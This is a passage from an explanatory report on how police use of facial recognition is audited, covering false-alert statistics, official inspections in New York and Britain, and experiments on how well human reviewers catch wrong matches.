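How surprising eight out of ten is depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. If half were Black and the software treated everyone alike, chance would produce eight or more about once in 18 times. If a fifth were Black, it would do so about once in 13,000 times. Both figures treat each false alert as independent of the others. The force's alert records cannot show which proportion is closer to the truth.

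Even a count of the crowd would not be enough to compare groups. OSAC explains that the comparison must account for the make-up of the watchlist, of the people who pass the camera, and of the people on the watchlist who are present. A force can look up its watchlist and estimate the make-up of the crowd, but it usually doesn't know which people on the watchlist were present.

### Measuring errors without keeping every face

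Police can count a sample of passers-by without storing their faces. OSAC compares several ways to count a crowd. The system's own tally is automatic, but it omits faces the software fails to detect and may count someone twice if they briefly disappear from view. Human counters are more accurate, but they are expensive and get tired. Counting only during chosen periods costs less, but those periods need to include both busy and quiet times. Separate counting software also misses people who are hidden from view.

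The counters could also note each person's apparent sex, age and ethnicity. A random sample of 1,000 people would give the share of women to within about three percentage points. But the counters would have to guess, especially about ethnicity, and many people would dislike being sorted by race as they walk down the street.

Someone could do this counting afterwards from ordinary video. South Wales Police deleted unmatched faces immediately but kept its camera footage for 31 days, so it could have estimated the share of women in its crowds. The footage is a privacy risk, because anyone who obtained it could run the faces through another system. Counting from footage a force already keeps adds little to that risk, but keeping footage longer in order to count would add more.

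Sampling hardly helps to find missed matches, because wanted people are so rare. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, 20 of them are wanted and the system misses two. A random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 4% chance of including either of those two, and somebody would still have to recognise them.

**Test subjects.** To measure misses, police can place known people in the crowd, a group OSAC calls a "Bluelist". OSAC advises police to add these people's pictures to the full watchlist, so that the system compares them with everyone on it and not just with each other.

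If 20 staff members each walk past five times and set off 90 correct alerts, the true positive rate is 90%. If the 100 passes were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, but the uncertainty is larger because the passes involve only 20 faces. Dividing the staff by sex and ethnicity would leave too few people in each group to say much about bias. Larger controlled tests, such as the *Equitability study* (2023), report both error rates for different demographic groups.

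Test subjects may also be easier to find than the people police are looking for. They know where the camera is, and their watchlist pictures may be recent and clear, whereas a wanted person may be avoiding cameras and police may have only an old custody photograph of them. A force that wants a realistic figure should use pictures similar to those it has of wanted people and tell test subjects not to look at the camera.

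Besides staff time, this requires some legal work. British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) treats its "Blue Watchlist" as general data processing rather than law enforcement, so the force needs a separate lawful basis for it. Test subjects are also a poor way to measure false alerts, which are now so rare that a test needs thousands or tens of thousands of passes. OSAC considers getting that many from volunteers alone almost impracticable and very expensive.

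**Sealed retention.** A system could encrypt the faces it would otherwise delete and give the key to an independent body, which could open the data only for an approved audit and would destroy it after a fixed period. The auditors could run the stored faces through the system again at a lower threshold and have people examine the additional possible matches. They would find some of the people the system missed, though not those whose faces it never detected. They could also estimate the make-up of the crowd.

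However, the faces of everyone who walked past would still exist. A court could order the key holder to open the data for a murder investigation, Parliament could change the rules, or somebody could steal the key. An audit would also require scanning thousands of innocent people a second time. Keeping a random 1% of faces would reduce these risks, but the sample would include almost none of the people the system missed.

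Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies of how organisations build privacy into software and described the evidence on resolving conflicts between duties to keep data and requests to erase it as sparse. Until that evidence improves, counting samples and sending test subjects past the cameras seem better choices for routine use, because neither requires police to keep the faces of people they are not looking for.

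## What have auditors found when they checked police records?

In November 2026 three official bodies published checks on police use of facial recognition: New York's inspector general for the police, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. All three could see records that the public cannot. They mostly checked whether staff had followed required steps and kept required records, which is process evidence. The reported figures include very little outcome evidence, such as how often a search led police to the wrong person.

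### New York: a published policy and skipped reviews

According to The Chief, a report released by New York's inspector general on 17 November found that the police department largely complies with the POST Act, the city's disclosure law, but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The department can have these gaps and still comply because the Act requires it to publish its rules, and officers can break published rules.

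The same office reached a similar verdict four years earlier in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). According to Biometric Update, the office judged the facial recognition policy largely compliant but found that it gave minimal information about how police used the technology. The office could not audit the searches themselves in 2022, so having figures about them now is progress.

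CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, relays the main figures from the local news site Patch. Its blog post *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that the department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the unreviewed searches at about 8,700, or 24 a day.

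The figures cover the Intelligence Division, which includes the Special Activities Unit, the unit that produced the match in the Trevis Williams case. Defence lawyers already distrusted this part of the department, and the figures may not apply to the specialist Facial Identification Section.

How serious the missing reviews are depends on how many of the 8,700 searches gave a detective a name, which the figures don't include. If most searches returned nobody worth pursuing, supervisors had little to review, but if a few thousand sent a name to a detective, a few thousand people became possible suspects on one employee's judgement. It also depends on how the auditors identified a missing review. If they looked for a supervisor's name in the records, some supervisors may have checked a match without writing it down. That would still be a failure of record keeping, but less dangerous than not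 checking the match at all.

Investigators also broke department policy by searching with publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. For example, a witness might say the thief looked like a certain actor, so police search with the actor's picture. The software then looks for people who resemble the actor, without using the thief's actual face. Researchers at Georgetown Law had already reported in 2019 that New York police used a photograph of Woody Harrelson to find a man who was later arrested for theft.

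The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and a police spokesperson replied that the department was reviewing the report. The inspector general's office reviews its past reports every year, so it will check what the department does next. The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) announced the twelfth such review, which covered 25 reports and one statement of findings.

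None of the reported figures shows how many of the 26,000 searches pointed to the wrong person, or how those errors were distributed across ethnic groups. The report includes the Legal Aid Society letter describing Trevis Williams's arrest, which involved a known wrong match, but one case is not enough to estimate an error rate. To do that, auditors would have to follow a sample of leads to the end of each investigation.

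Legal Aid's lawyers already knew from their clients' cases that the intelligence unit worked differently. But defence lawyers see only cases that end in a charge, so nobody outside the department could have worked out that a third of one division's searches had no review.

### England and Wales: what investigators think a match is

HMICFRS, the inspectorate for England and Wales, examined police forces and the National Crime Agency after laboratory tests found bias in the search software of the Police National Database. In the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, officials said police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from that bias. The government still asked HMICFRS to inspect those safeguards, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator.

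The auditors published their findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's coverage, quotes several of them. Some investigators did not know that search results "were intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. Some did not always look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

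These findings are serious because the rule that a match is only intelligence is one of the main protections against wrongful arrest, and it can't protect anyone if the investigator doesn't know about it. The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which make a reliable result less likely. Robert Williams's arrest involved both a poor picture and a detective who trusted the result.

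CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 215,600 searches. The post also reports that police do not always log their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

The 74% counts every search that returned a face, whether or not it belonged to the right person, so it is not a success rate. "A small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors read. If police wrongly acted on one in a thousand of the searches that returned a face, about 216 people a year would be affected.

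Reading a few hundred files would not settle whether the rate is that high. Suppose inspectors picked *n* of these searches at random, followed each to its end and found no wrongful arrest. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 400 files, the inspectors could be reasonably confident only that the rate was below 0.75%, which could still mean about 1,600 wrongful arrests a year. They would need about 3,000 files to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. Inspectors can therefore discover bad habits from a modest sample, but they can't show that rare, serious harm is absent. A random sample would also miss any search that staff had failed to record.

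In Scotland, by contrast, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's 2025 *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that almost 98% of searches produced no match or intelligence lead. The most likely explanation is that the English and Welsh figure covers all faces returned by the software, while the Scottish one covers only the matches left after a person had reviewed them. If so, most possible matches come to nothing, as expected from a system that returns lookalikes. But the forces may also use different settings or search for different kinds of suspect.

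The Scottish reviewers also found that Police Scotland had no specific policy on these searches. Computer Weekly reported gaps in the data on how much Scottish police used them. Assistant Chief Constable Steve Johnson promised to consider the recommendations in full and said work was under way to improve the quality of custody photographs.

### Pictures that police should have deleted

HMICFRS also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. In February 2023, the then biometrics commissioner had already estimated that the Police National Database probably held several million custody images unlawfully, Computer Weekly reported. Police and the Home Office started a national programme that October to make forces more consistent. Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared* describes earlier inspections that plausibly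 attributed the delay to staff having to delete most images by hand, which took a very long time.

Old pictures are a problem for accuracy as well as privacy, because everyone in the gallery is a possible false match. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. If, for example, 3 million of them should not be there, and all pictures are equally likely to cause a false match, about one false match in six would involve a picture that police had no right to search.

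The inspectors found that forces were still keeping pictures past their deletion date, but the reported findings do not include the number of wrong leads that resulted. An auditor could find this out fairly easily by checking a sample of candidate lists for such pictures, without having to decide whether any match was right.

### How the police responded

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". In the statement as Bot Mutiny quotes it, he does not address the investigators who thought a match was evidence.

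Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the same inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, of which there were about 250,000 in 2024. Its criticism is more credible because it does not oppose the technology, but its earlier advice raises an awkward question about whether it encouraged forces to search more before it knew how well they handled the results.

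Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it alarming that officers were treating matches as evidence. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on facial recognition, said that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and that the report gave examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestion without further checks.

The inspectors partly blamed Parliament, because without a comprehensive law, forces struggle to understand their legal basis for searching and which safeguards they owe the public. Ministers had promised such a law a week earlier. It may help, but investigators can learn without it that a match is only a lead.

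### What the ICO's ratings measure

The ICO has audited several police forces for compliance with data protection law, using four ratings from "high" to "very limited". In November 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police the second-highest rating, "reasonable", and made 29 recommendations, three of them urgent.

"Reasonable" means that an organisation mostly has suitable controls but needs to improve some of them. The rating does not measure the software's accuracy, so a force with mediocre software could get the same rating as one with excellent software if both had assessed the risks, trained their staff and kept proper records. The ICO does look at whether forces check accuracy and bias, but that is different from testing the software itself.

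The earlier audits covered quite different uses. ICO (2025) described its first, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, as a "snapshot in time" that did not approve use by other forces. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) discussed audits of two more forces. At Leicestershire Police, the ICO examined only retrospective searches because the force was not using live facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that Leicestershire also received a "reasonable" rating. Although the force had been using the technology since 2015, the ICO recommended better technical training for its staff.

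Essex Police had paused its live cameras before the auditors arrived, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. This is probably the most encouraging case here, because the force found the risk itself and stopped without being ordered to.

An ICO report in August 2026 found that police forces met expected standards in some areas but that compliance was "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Senior oversight and staff's understanding of their own responsibilities were weak, and Leslie's chain of human responsibility depends on both. Other weak areas were records of where personal information came from and who received it, and the sources and retention of pictures for retrospective searches. Police accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part.

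Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective use. A likely reason is that live deployments happen in public and police publish the results, while an officer can run a retrospective search from a desk.

South Wales Police and Gwent Police welcomed their audit as independent assurance about compliance with data protection law, which is a fair description. In the same reply, quoted by Computer Weekly, they also said that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and that there had been no false alerts for several years. Those claims may be right, but the audit does not establish them. The published summary listed each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but not the problem it was meant to fix.

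### The bias that nobody mentioned to the regulator

The ICO had been monitoring police facial recognition since 2016 when it published its first audit in August 2025. In late November, it learned that the algorithm used to search the Police National Database had a history of bias. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

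In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

This is a strong reason not to rely on process audits alone. The regulator had legal powers, specialist staff and years of contact with the police, but still did not know about the fault most likely to harm people unfairly. Well-kept training records would not have revealed it. Someone had to run the software on a large number of faces and compare the errors, and then the police had to pass on the result. An auditor can reduce the risk that police don't pass on results by asking every force for all the test results it holds, including those for settings it decided not to use.

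### American agencies that did not know what their staff used

In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all of them used systems owned by somebody outside the federal government, such as a state or a company. Only one of the 14 knew which outside systems its employees were using.

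One agency told the GAO's auditors that its staff used no such systems, then polled them and found that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. Another agency also had to ask its staff, who answered from memory. The agencies had no records of this use, so no outsider could have found it by checking their records. The GAO's main contribution was to prompt the agencies to investigate.

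The GAO recommended that the other thirteen agencies track which systems their employees used and assess the risks, and most of them agreed. A second GAO report, in 2023, looked at seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had begun using commercial or non-profit facial recognition services without requiring training in the technology, and staff ran about 60,000 searches while there was no such requirement. By April 2023, two agencies required training.

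Both reports examined whether agencies knew what their staff were doing, but neither measured wrong matches. An agency has to know what its staff are doing before it can count mistakes.

Federal practice has changed a lot since then. Immigration agents now have their own app, Mobile Fortify, and the White House's 2025 memorandum sets rules for such systems. Searches made through an official app should be easier to count than those made through dozens of borrowed accounts with state police and private companies. But the app also makes searching much easier, and a complete count of scans would not show how many people agents had misidentified.

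### What the public can check without an auditor

Outsiders can check live deployments fairly well in Britain. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a table on the government's website, gives the watchlist size, threshold, alerts, incorrect alerts, arrests and faces scanned for each deployment. At the port of Holyhead, for example, a camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942, and produced no alerts.

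By the calculation above, finding no false alerts among 2,038 faces is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 680, so this deployment alone does not show that the system met the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. Readers could conclude much more from several months of such tables.

London's records have allowed this kind of scrutiny for years. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green Party member of the London Assembly, tracks the Metropolitan Police's deployments and presents the results as an alternative to the force's account. The report is openly critical, but anyone who disagrees can check it against the same public log.

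There is no equivalent public record listing each retrospective search, for good reason. A list of case numbers and offences could warn a suspect or identify a victim. People outside the police therefore depend on totals, court cases and freedom of information requests.

Requests for information can turn up evidence about outcomes that an audit leaves out. Bot Mutiny relays figures from one such request about South Wales Police, a force that the ICO had audited. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in face scans that officers started themselves, but about 7% of the population. If everyone scanned lived in the area, a person from an ethnic minority was roughly four times as likely to be scanned as a white person. The figures don't prove that officers chose people by race, because some of those scanned were probably visitors and officers may patrol more diverse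 districts more often, but they leave the force with a disparity to explain.

The table compares what outsiders already had with what an auditor could add.

| Finding | What outsiders had | What inside access added |
|---|---|---|
| New York police searched with pictures of well-known people | Georgetown's 2019 report | Official confirmation in 2026 |
| Staff skipped supervisors' reviews | Legal Aid's complaints about how one unit worked | The share of searches, about a third |
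| British police kept custody images too long | A commissioner's estimate in 2023 | Evidence from inside forces that it continued |
| Investigators mistook a match for evidence | Individual cases that reached court | Evidence of how investigators understood the rule |
| Federal agencies did not track outside systems | Almost nothing | A survey that agencies had to research |

Auditors were most useful for finding out how common a practice was and what staff believed. Outsiders often discovered a practice before auditors did, sometimes years before, because a defence lawyer with a client in custody has a pressing reason to look.

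Police could publish more about retrospective searches without identifying anyone. A yearly table could show how many searches they ran, how many returned a face, produced a lead or led to an arrest, and how many arrested people the police later cleared. They could break each figure down by ethnic group where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy. A decent log would be enough to supply the first few figures, but to count the people later cleared, police would have to go back to each case months later and record how it ended. They would also have to report unresolved cases separately.

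## Does a human check catch wrong matches?

Nearly every safeguard in these laws and policies depends on a person looking at two faces and deciding whether they match. Guidance from American police chiefs calls this review "arguably the most important" step, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces. Inspectors in England and Wales found officers who trusted matches too much, but the reported findings don't show how often reviewers accepted a wrong match. Laboratory experiments can measure this because the experimenters know who is in each picture.

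### Matching strangers

Most people are very good at matching faces they know, so they may not realise how hard it is to match two pictures of a stranger. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in the Sydney passport office. As each student came to the desk, the officer saw a photograph for up to ten seconds and judged whether it showed that student. Officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

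Fraud is probably harder to spot in practice than in the experiment, where the genuine photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to pick each impostor from a small, varied group of students. Officers who had done the job for twenty years were no more accurate than recent recruits. On a standard test of 40 pairs, the officers got 79% right, against 81% for the general public. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether a decision was correct, so they have little chance to learn. Some individuals made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

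Checking a list of candidates is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people real passport photographs, each with a list of lookalikes that commercial software had found. Untrained people made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better.

Specialists do better than this but still make many errors. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on the same kind of test of 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76%. Only seven of them took part, so their lead over the examiners may be due to chance.

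### Experts and algorithms, alone and combined

The best evidence for human review comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Five groups of people rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The professionals and super-recognisers had three months to do the test, while students did it in one sitting.

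The scores below measure how well the ratings separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A score of 1 means every same-person pair got a higher rating than every different-person pair, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who judged the pairs | Number tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 |
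| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Ten students' ratings averaged | Random groups of ten | 0.88 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 1 | 0.96 |
| One examiner averaged with that algorithm | 57 | 1.00 |

Examiners also gave their strongest rating to fewer than 1% of the pairs that showed different people. But every specialist group had at least one member who did worse than the median student, so a job title does not guarantee accuracy.

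One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. Phillips and colleagues think this is because people and software have different strengths and weaknesses, so averaging their judgements cancels out some of the errors. Police also use both, but the experiment doesn't show that they get this benefit, because its examiners never saw the algorithm's answer and the researchers averaged the two judgements afterwards. In a police search, the software runs first and determines which faces the reviewer sees. If it selects the wrong person, it does so because that person scored highly, so averaging in the score would make the result worse.

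### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing a verdict first affects people's own judgement of whether two faces match. They showed 12 pairs of faces to 376 volunteers. Some volunteers saw no verdict, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels gave no useful information.

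With no label, volunteers wrongly matched 19% of the pairs showing different people. This rose to 25% when the label read "same" and fell to 17% when it read "different". It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

Howard and colleagues also found that the labels had this effect by making people willing to call two faces a match on less resemblance. People did not become worse at telling whether two faces belonged to the same person, which they would have if the labels had distracted them from the faces. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not help much.

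Reviewers could avoid this by deciding before they see the software's answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order with 129 people. Each person saw a pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, recorded a decision, and then saw the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. They could then change their decision.

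People were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. They would have done better by always copying the system. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They were much more likely to switch to the wrong answer if they had been guessing than if they had been sure. The system made only six errors. The faces had also disappeared by the time people could change their answers, so a police reviewer who can look again might be better at resisting the system's errors. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had already found that people often failed to correct a system's errors, even when it erred only on pairs that most people find easy.

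Details about a candidate can mislead a human checker more than a confidence score can. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a criminal's picture with three candidates, none of whom was the criminal. In one task, they randomly assigned the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the face with the highest score looked most like the criminal, but they picked each of the three about equally often.

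In the other task, each candidate came with a random piece of biography. Among people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with previous convictions for similar crimes and 23% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The other 26% chose a man who, according to the same screen, was in prison when the crime happened. Most participants failed a later attention check, so many may not have read closely. The two tasks also used different faces, of different races, which makes it hard to say whether biography is more dangerous than a score.

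### Why a wrong candidate looks right

In most of these experiments, the impostors were chosen from small groups. A face search engine searches millions of faces, and the person it returns by mistake is one of the strangers in the gallery who look most like the person being searched for.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers false matches from four current commercial algorithms, mixed with some genuine matches. At loose thresholds, which wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At strict thresholds, which wrongly match between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs, they accepted 21%. A strict threshold removes the obvious mistakes and leaves those most likely to fool a person too.

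A stricter threshold still lets fewer wrong matches through overall, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose software compares a million pairs of different people. If it wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, it makes 1,000 false matches, and on these figures reviewers would accept around 90. If it wrongly matches one in 100,000, it makes 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept about two. The human check adds less protection at the strict setting, but that is no reason to loosen the threshold.

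At the strictest setting, volunteers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate on their own. A police force that chooses software only by its published error rates could therefore buy the product whose mistakes are hardest for people to spot.

These volunteers had no training, which probably made them worse than professionals. But other conditions helped them. Their pictures were sharp, they didn't know what the algorithm had decided, and the gallery was tiny by police standards. By the formula for gallery size, a search of the 49 million images in the Robert Williams case, with a false match rate of one in a million, would return about 49 wrong faces, each at least as similar to the search photo as the faces in the experiment's hardest pairs were to each other.

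Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Eden Clothier and colleagues in which newer algorithms filled candidate lists with faces that were easier to confuse. Reviewers then made more mistakes, whether or not the right person was on the list. The paper also cites research on Australian government face examiners, who raised more false alarms and found fewer true matches as their lists grew from 10 faces to 100; the lists in the Williams case had 243.

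### How a line-up repeats the mistake

Police often treat a witness's choice from a line-up as confirmation of a match. Argueta and colleagues tested this assumption with 104 people recruited at an American university. Each participant studied a picture of a "suspect", sorted eight photographs by whether they showed him, waited a minute, and then saw six faces one at a time.

In most of the line-ups, the suspect was replaced by the most similar stranger an algorithm could find in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five faces, known as fillers, stayed the same.

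| Gallery searched for the lookalike | Picked the lookalike | Picked any of the five fillers | Correctly picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the smallest gallery, participants picked the lookalike only slightly more often than an average filler (8% against about 6%). With the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as an average filler (20% against about 8%). In a real case, choosing a filler does little harm because police know the filler is innocent, but choosing the lookalike gives them an apparent eyewitness against him.

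The evidence is thin. The 20% comes from 21 choices in 104 line-ups, all the faces were of Black men, and the largest gallery came from a different release of the photograph collection. The results also hardly differed between galleries of 500 and 5,000, so they don't show how the risk grows with gallery size. But the explanation is simple. The witness and the software respond to the same resemblance, and it is hard to see why that would change with a gallery of 49 million.

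The arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit suggests how strong this effect can be. A search led police to Woodruff, and the victim picked an old driving licence photograph of her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not described the culprit as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Police could choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, but witnesses would then find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 instead forbids a line-up based on a facial recognition lead alone, as Detroit's settlement does. This seems the better remedy, because the suspect's resemblance to the culprit is not a second piece of evidence, whichever fillers police choose.

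### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose that each of two reviewers accepts 21% of wrong candidates, as the untrained volunteers did at strict thresholds. The chance that both accept the same wrong candidate is:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that both miss a wrong match is 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4.4%. The second reviewer would then catch almost four in five of the mistakes that got past the first. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the chance remains 21% and the second review catches no additional mistakes.

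Putting reviewers in separate rooms doesn't make their errors independent, because some faces fool almost everybody. Suppose that 80 of every 100 wrong candidates are easy to reject and 20 are close lookalikes. Each reviewer, working alone, accepts 5% of the easy ones and 85% of the lookalikes, which still comes to 21% overall. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Wrong candidates | Number | First reviewer accepts | Both accept |
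|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reject | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Close lookalikes | 20 | 17 | 14.5 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 14.7 |

The second reviewer now stops only about 6 of the 21 mistakes, even though neither reviewer knows what the other decided. A second reviewer who does know would probably stop fewer, because a human's verdict swayed the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment as much as a computer's did. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify an identification can prevent that influence, but it can't prevent both people from finding the same faces difficult. To catch the mistakes that result, a force would need reviewers who make different mistakes, or evidence unrelated to the face.

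Requiring two people to agree also loses genuine matches. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' test recognised only 67% of genuine matches, and two independent reviewers at that level would both recognise about 45%. Police may think that fewer wrongful arrests justify this loss, but they should be aware of it.

### What happened on the street

Officers may do better than laboratory volunteers, who have nothing at stake. In the early London deployments covered by Fussey and Murray's 2019 review, officers checking the alerts dismissed 16 of 42 matches and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and 14 of the 22 who were stopped were the wrong person.

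Even if all 16 dismissed alerts were wrong, the reviewers caught 16 of at least 30 false matches, just over half. Untrained people rejected about four in five false matches in Edakoth and colleagues' hardest condition. The comparison is rough, because the officers worked from pictures of a moving crowd and had to decide before the person walked away. Fussey and Murray also described a presumption in favour of intervening, which would make officers more likely to accept a doubtful alert.

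In live use, the street stop is another check because officers can ask for a name and documents. It corrects many errors, but only after an innocent person has been stopped, and Shaun Thompson's documents did not end his stop quickly. False alerts are also much rarer now, which is good for passers-by but gives officers more reason to trust an alert that is wrong.

Not all officers trust the technology. In *Policing faces* (2021), Lachlan Urquhart and Diana Miranda drew on interviews with 26 front-line officers and found scepticism about live facial recognition at the time, alongside optimism about its future. A sceptical officer may be readier to dismiss a false alert. However, interviews are weak evidence of how officers handle alerts on a busy street, and the scepticism may fade as the software improves.

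### Is human oversight worth requiring?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the person who made the final decision.

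Much of the evidence on faces supports Green. Ordinary reviewers miss many errors, and seeing the software's answer makes them miss more. In New York, a third of one police division's searches apparently had no supervisor's review. A police force that defends its accuracy by saying "an officer always checks" probably doesn't know how often those checks are wrong.

Even untrained volunteers rejected most false matches, and trained examiners are much better than the public. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face*, Noyes (2025) found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams outperformed untrained people even when one face in each pair wore a mask. Because ability varies so much and stays fairly stable from test to test, White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by how well they match faces. This would probably help more than another short training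 course, since nearly all the passport officers had already taken one.

Experts may also be less inclined to defer to a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined research on people who use AI advice in many fields. The studies with the clearest signs of over-reliance mostly tested people who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The four studies that found no signs of over-reliance all tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. However, none of this research concerned faces. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a study in which misleading information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as students.

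To reduce that influence, Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing candidates' biographies, hiding the scores, shuffling the list, and having a second person check the result without knowing the first person's decision. They did not test these measures, and hiding the scores can deprive reviewers of a useful warning when a score is low. As an alternative, they suggest revealing the scores after the reviewer has recorded a decision and documenting any change of mind. An auditor could then see how often reviewers changed their decisions to agree with the software.

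Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before adopting an algorithm. The public would have to review and approve the case. This is quite practical for facial recognition, since a police force can test its own reviewers on searches where it knows the answer.

A police force could test its reviewers during ordinary work. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include faces of people who cannot be the culprit, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one, the force has found an error without arresting anybody.

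## What do accuracy and bias tests establish?

Testers can check facial recognition software by giving it images of people whose identities they know and counting its mistakes. The results depend heavily on the test conditions. Essex Police uses live facial recognition software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Corsight's algorithms correctly identified 99.8% of people in a US government test, 89% in a National Physical Laboratory test, and 50.7% when University of Cambridge researchers tested them with police vans in Chelmsford.

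### Three kinds of test

In a laboratory benchmark, testers run algorithms on stored photographs. NIST does this for vendors from many countries. Every algorithm is run on the same photographs, so products can be compared fairly, and there are enough photographs to measure very low error rates.

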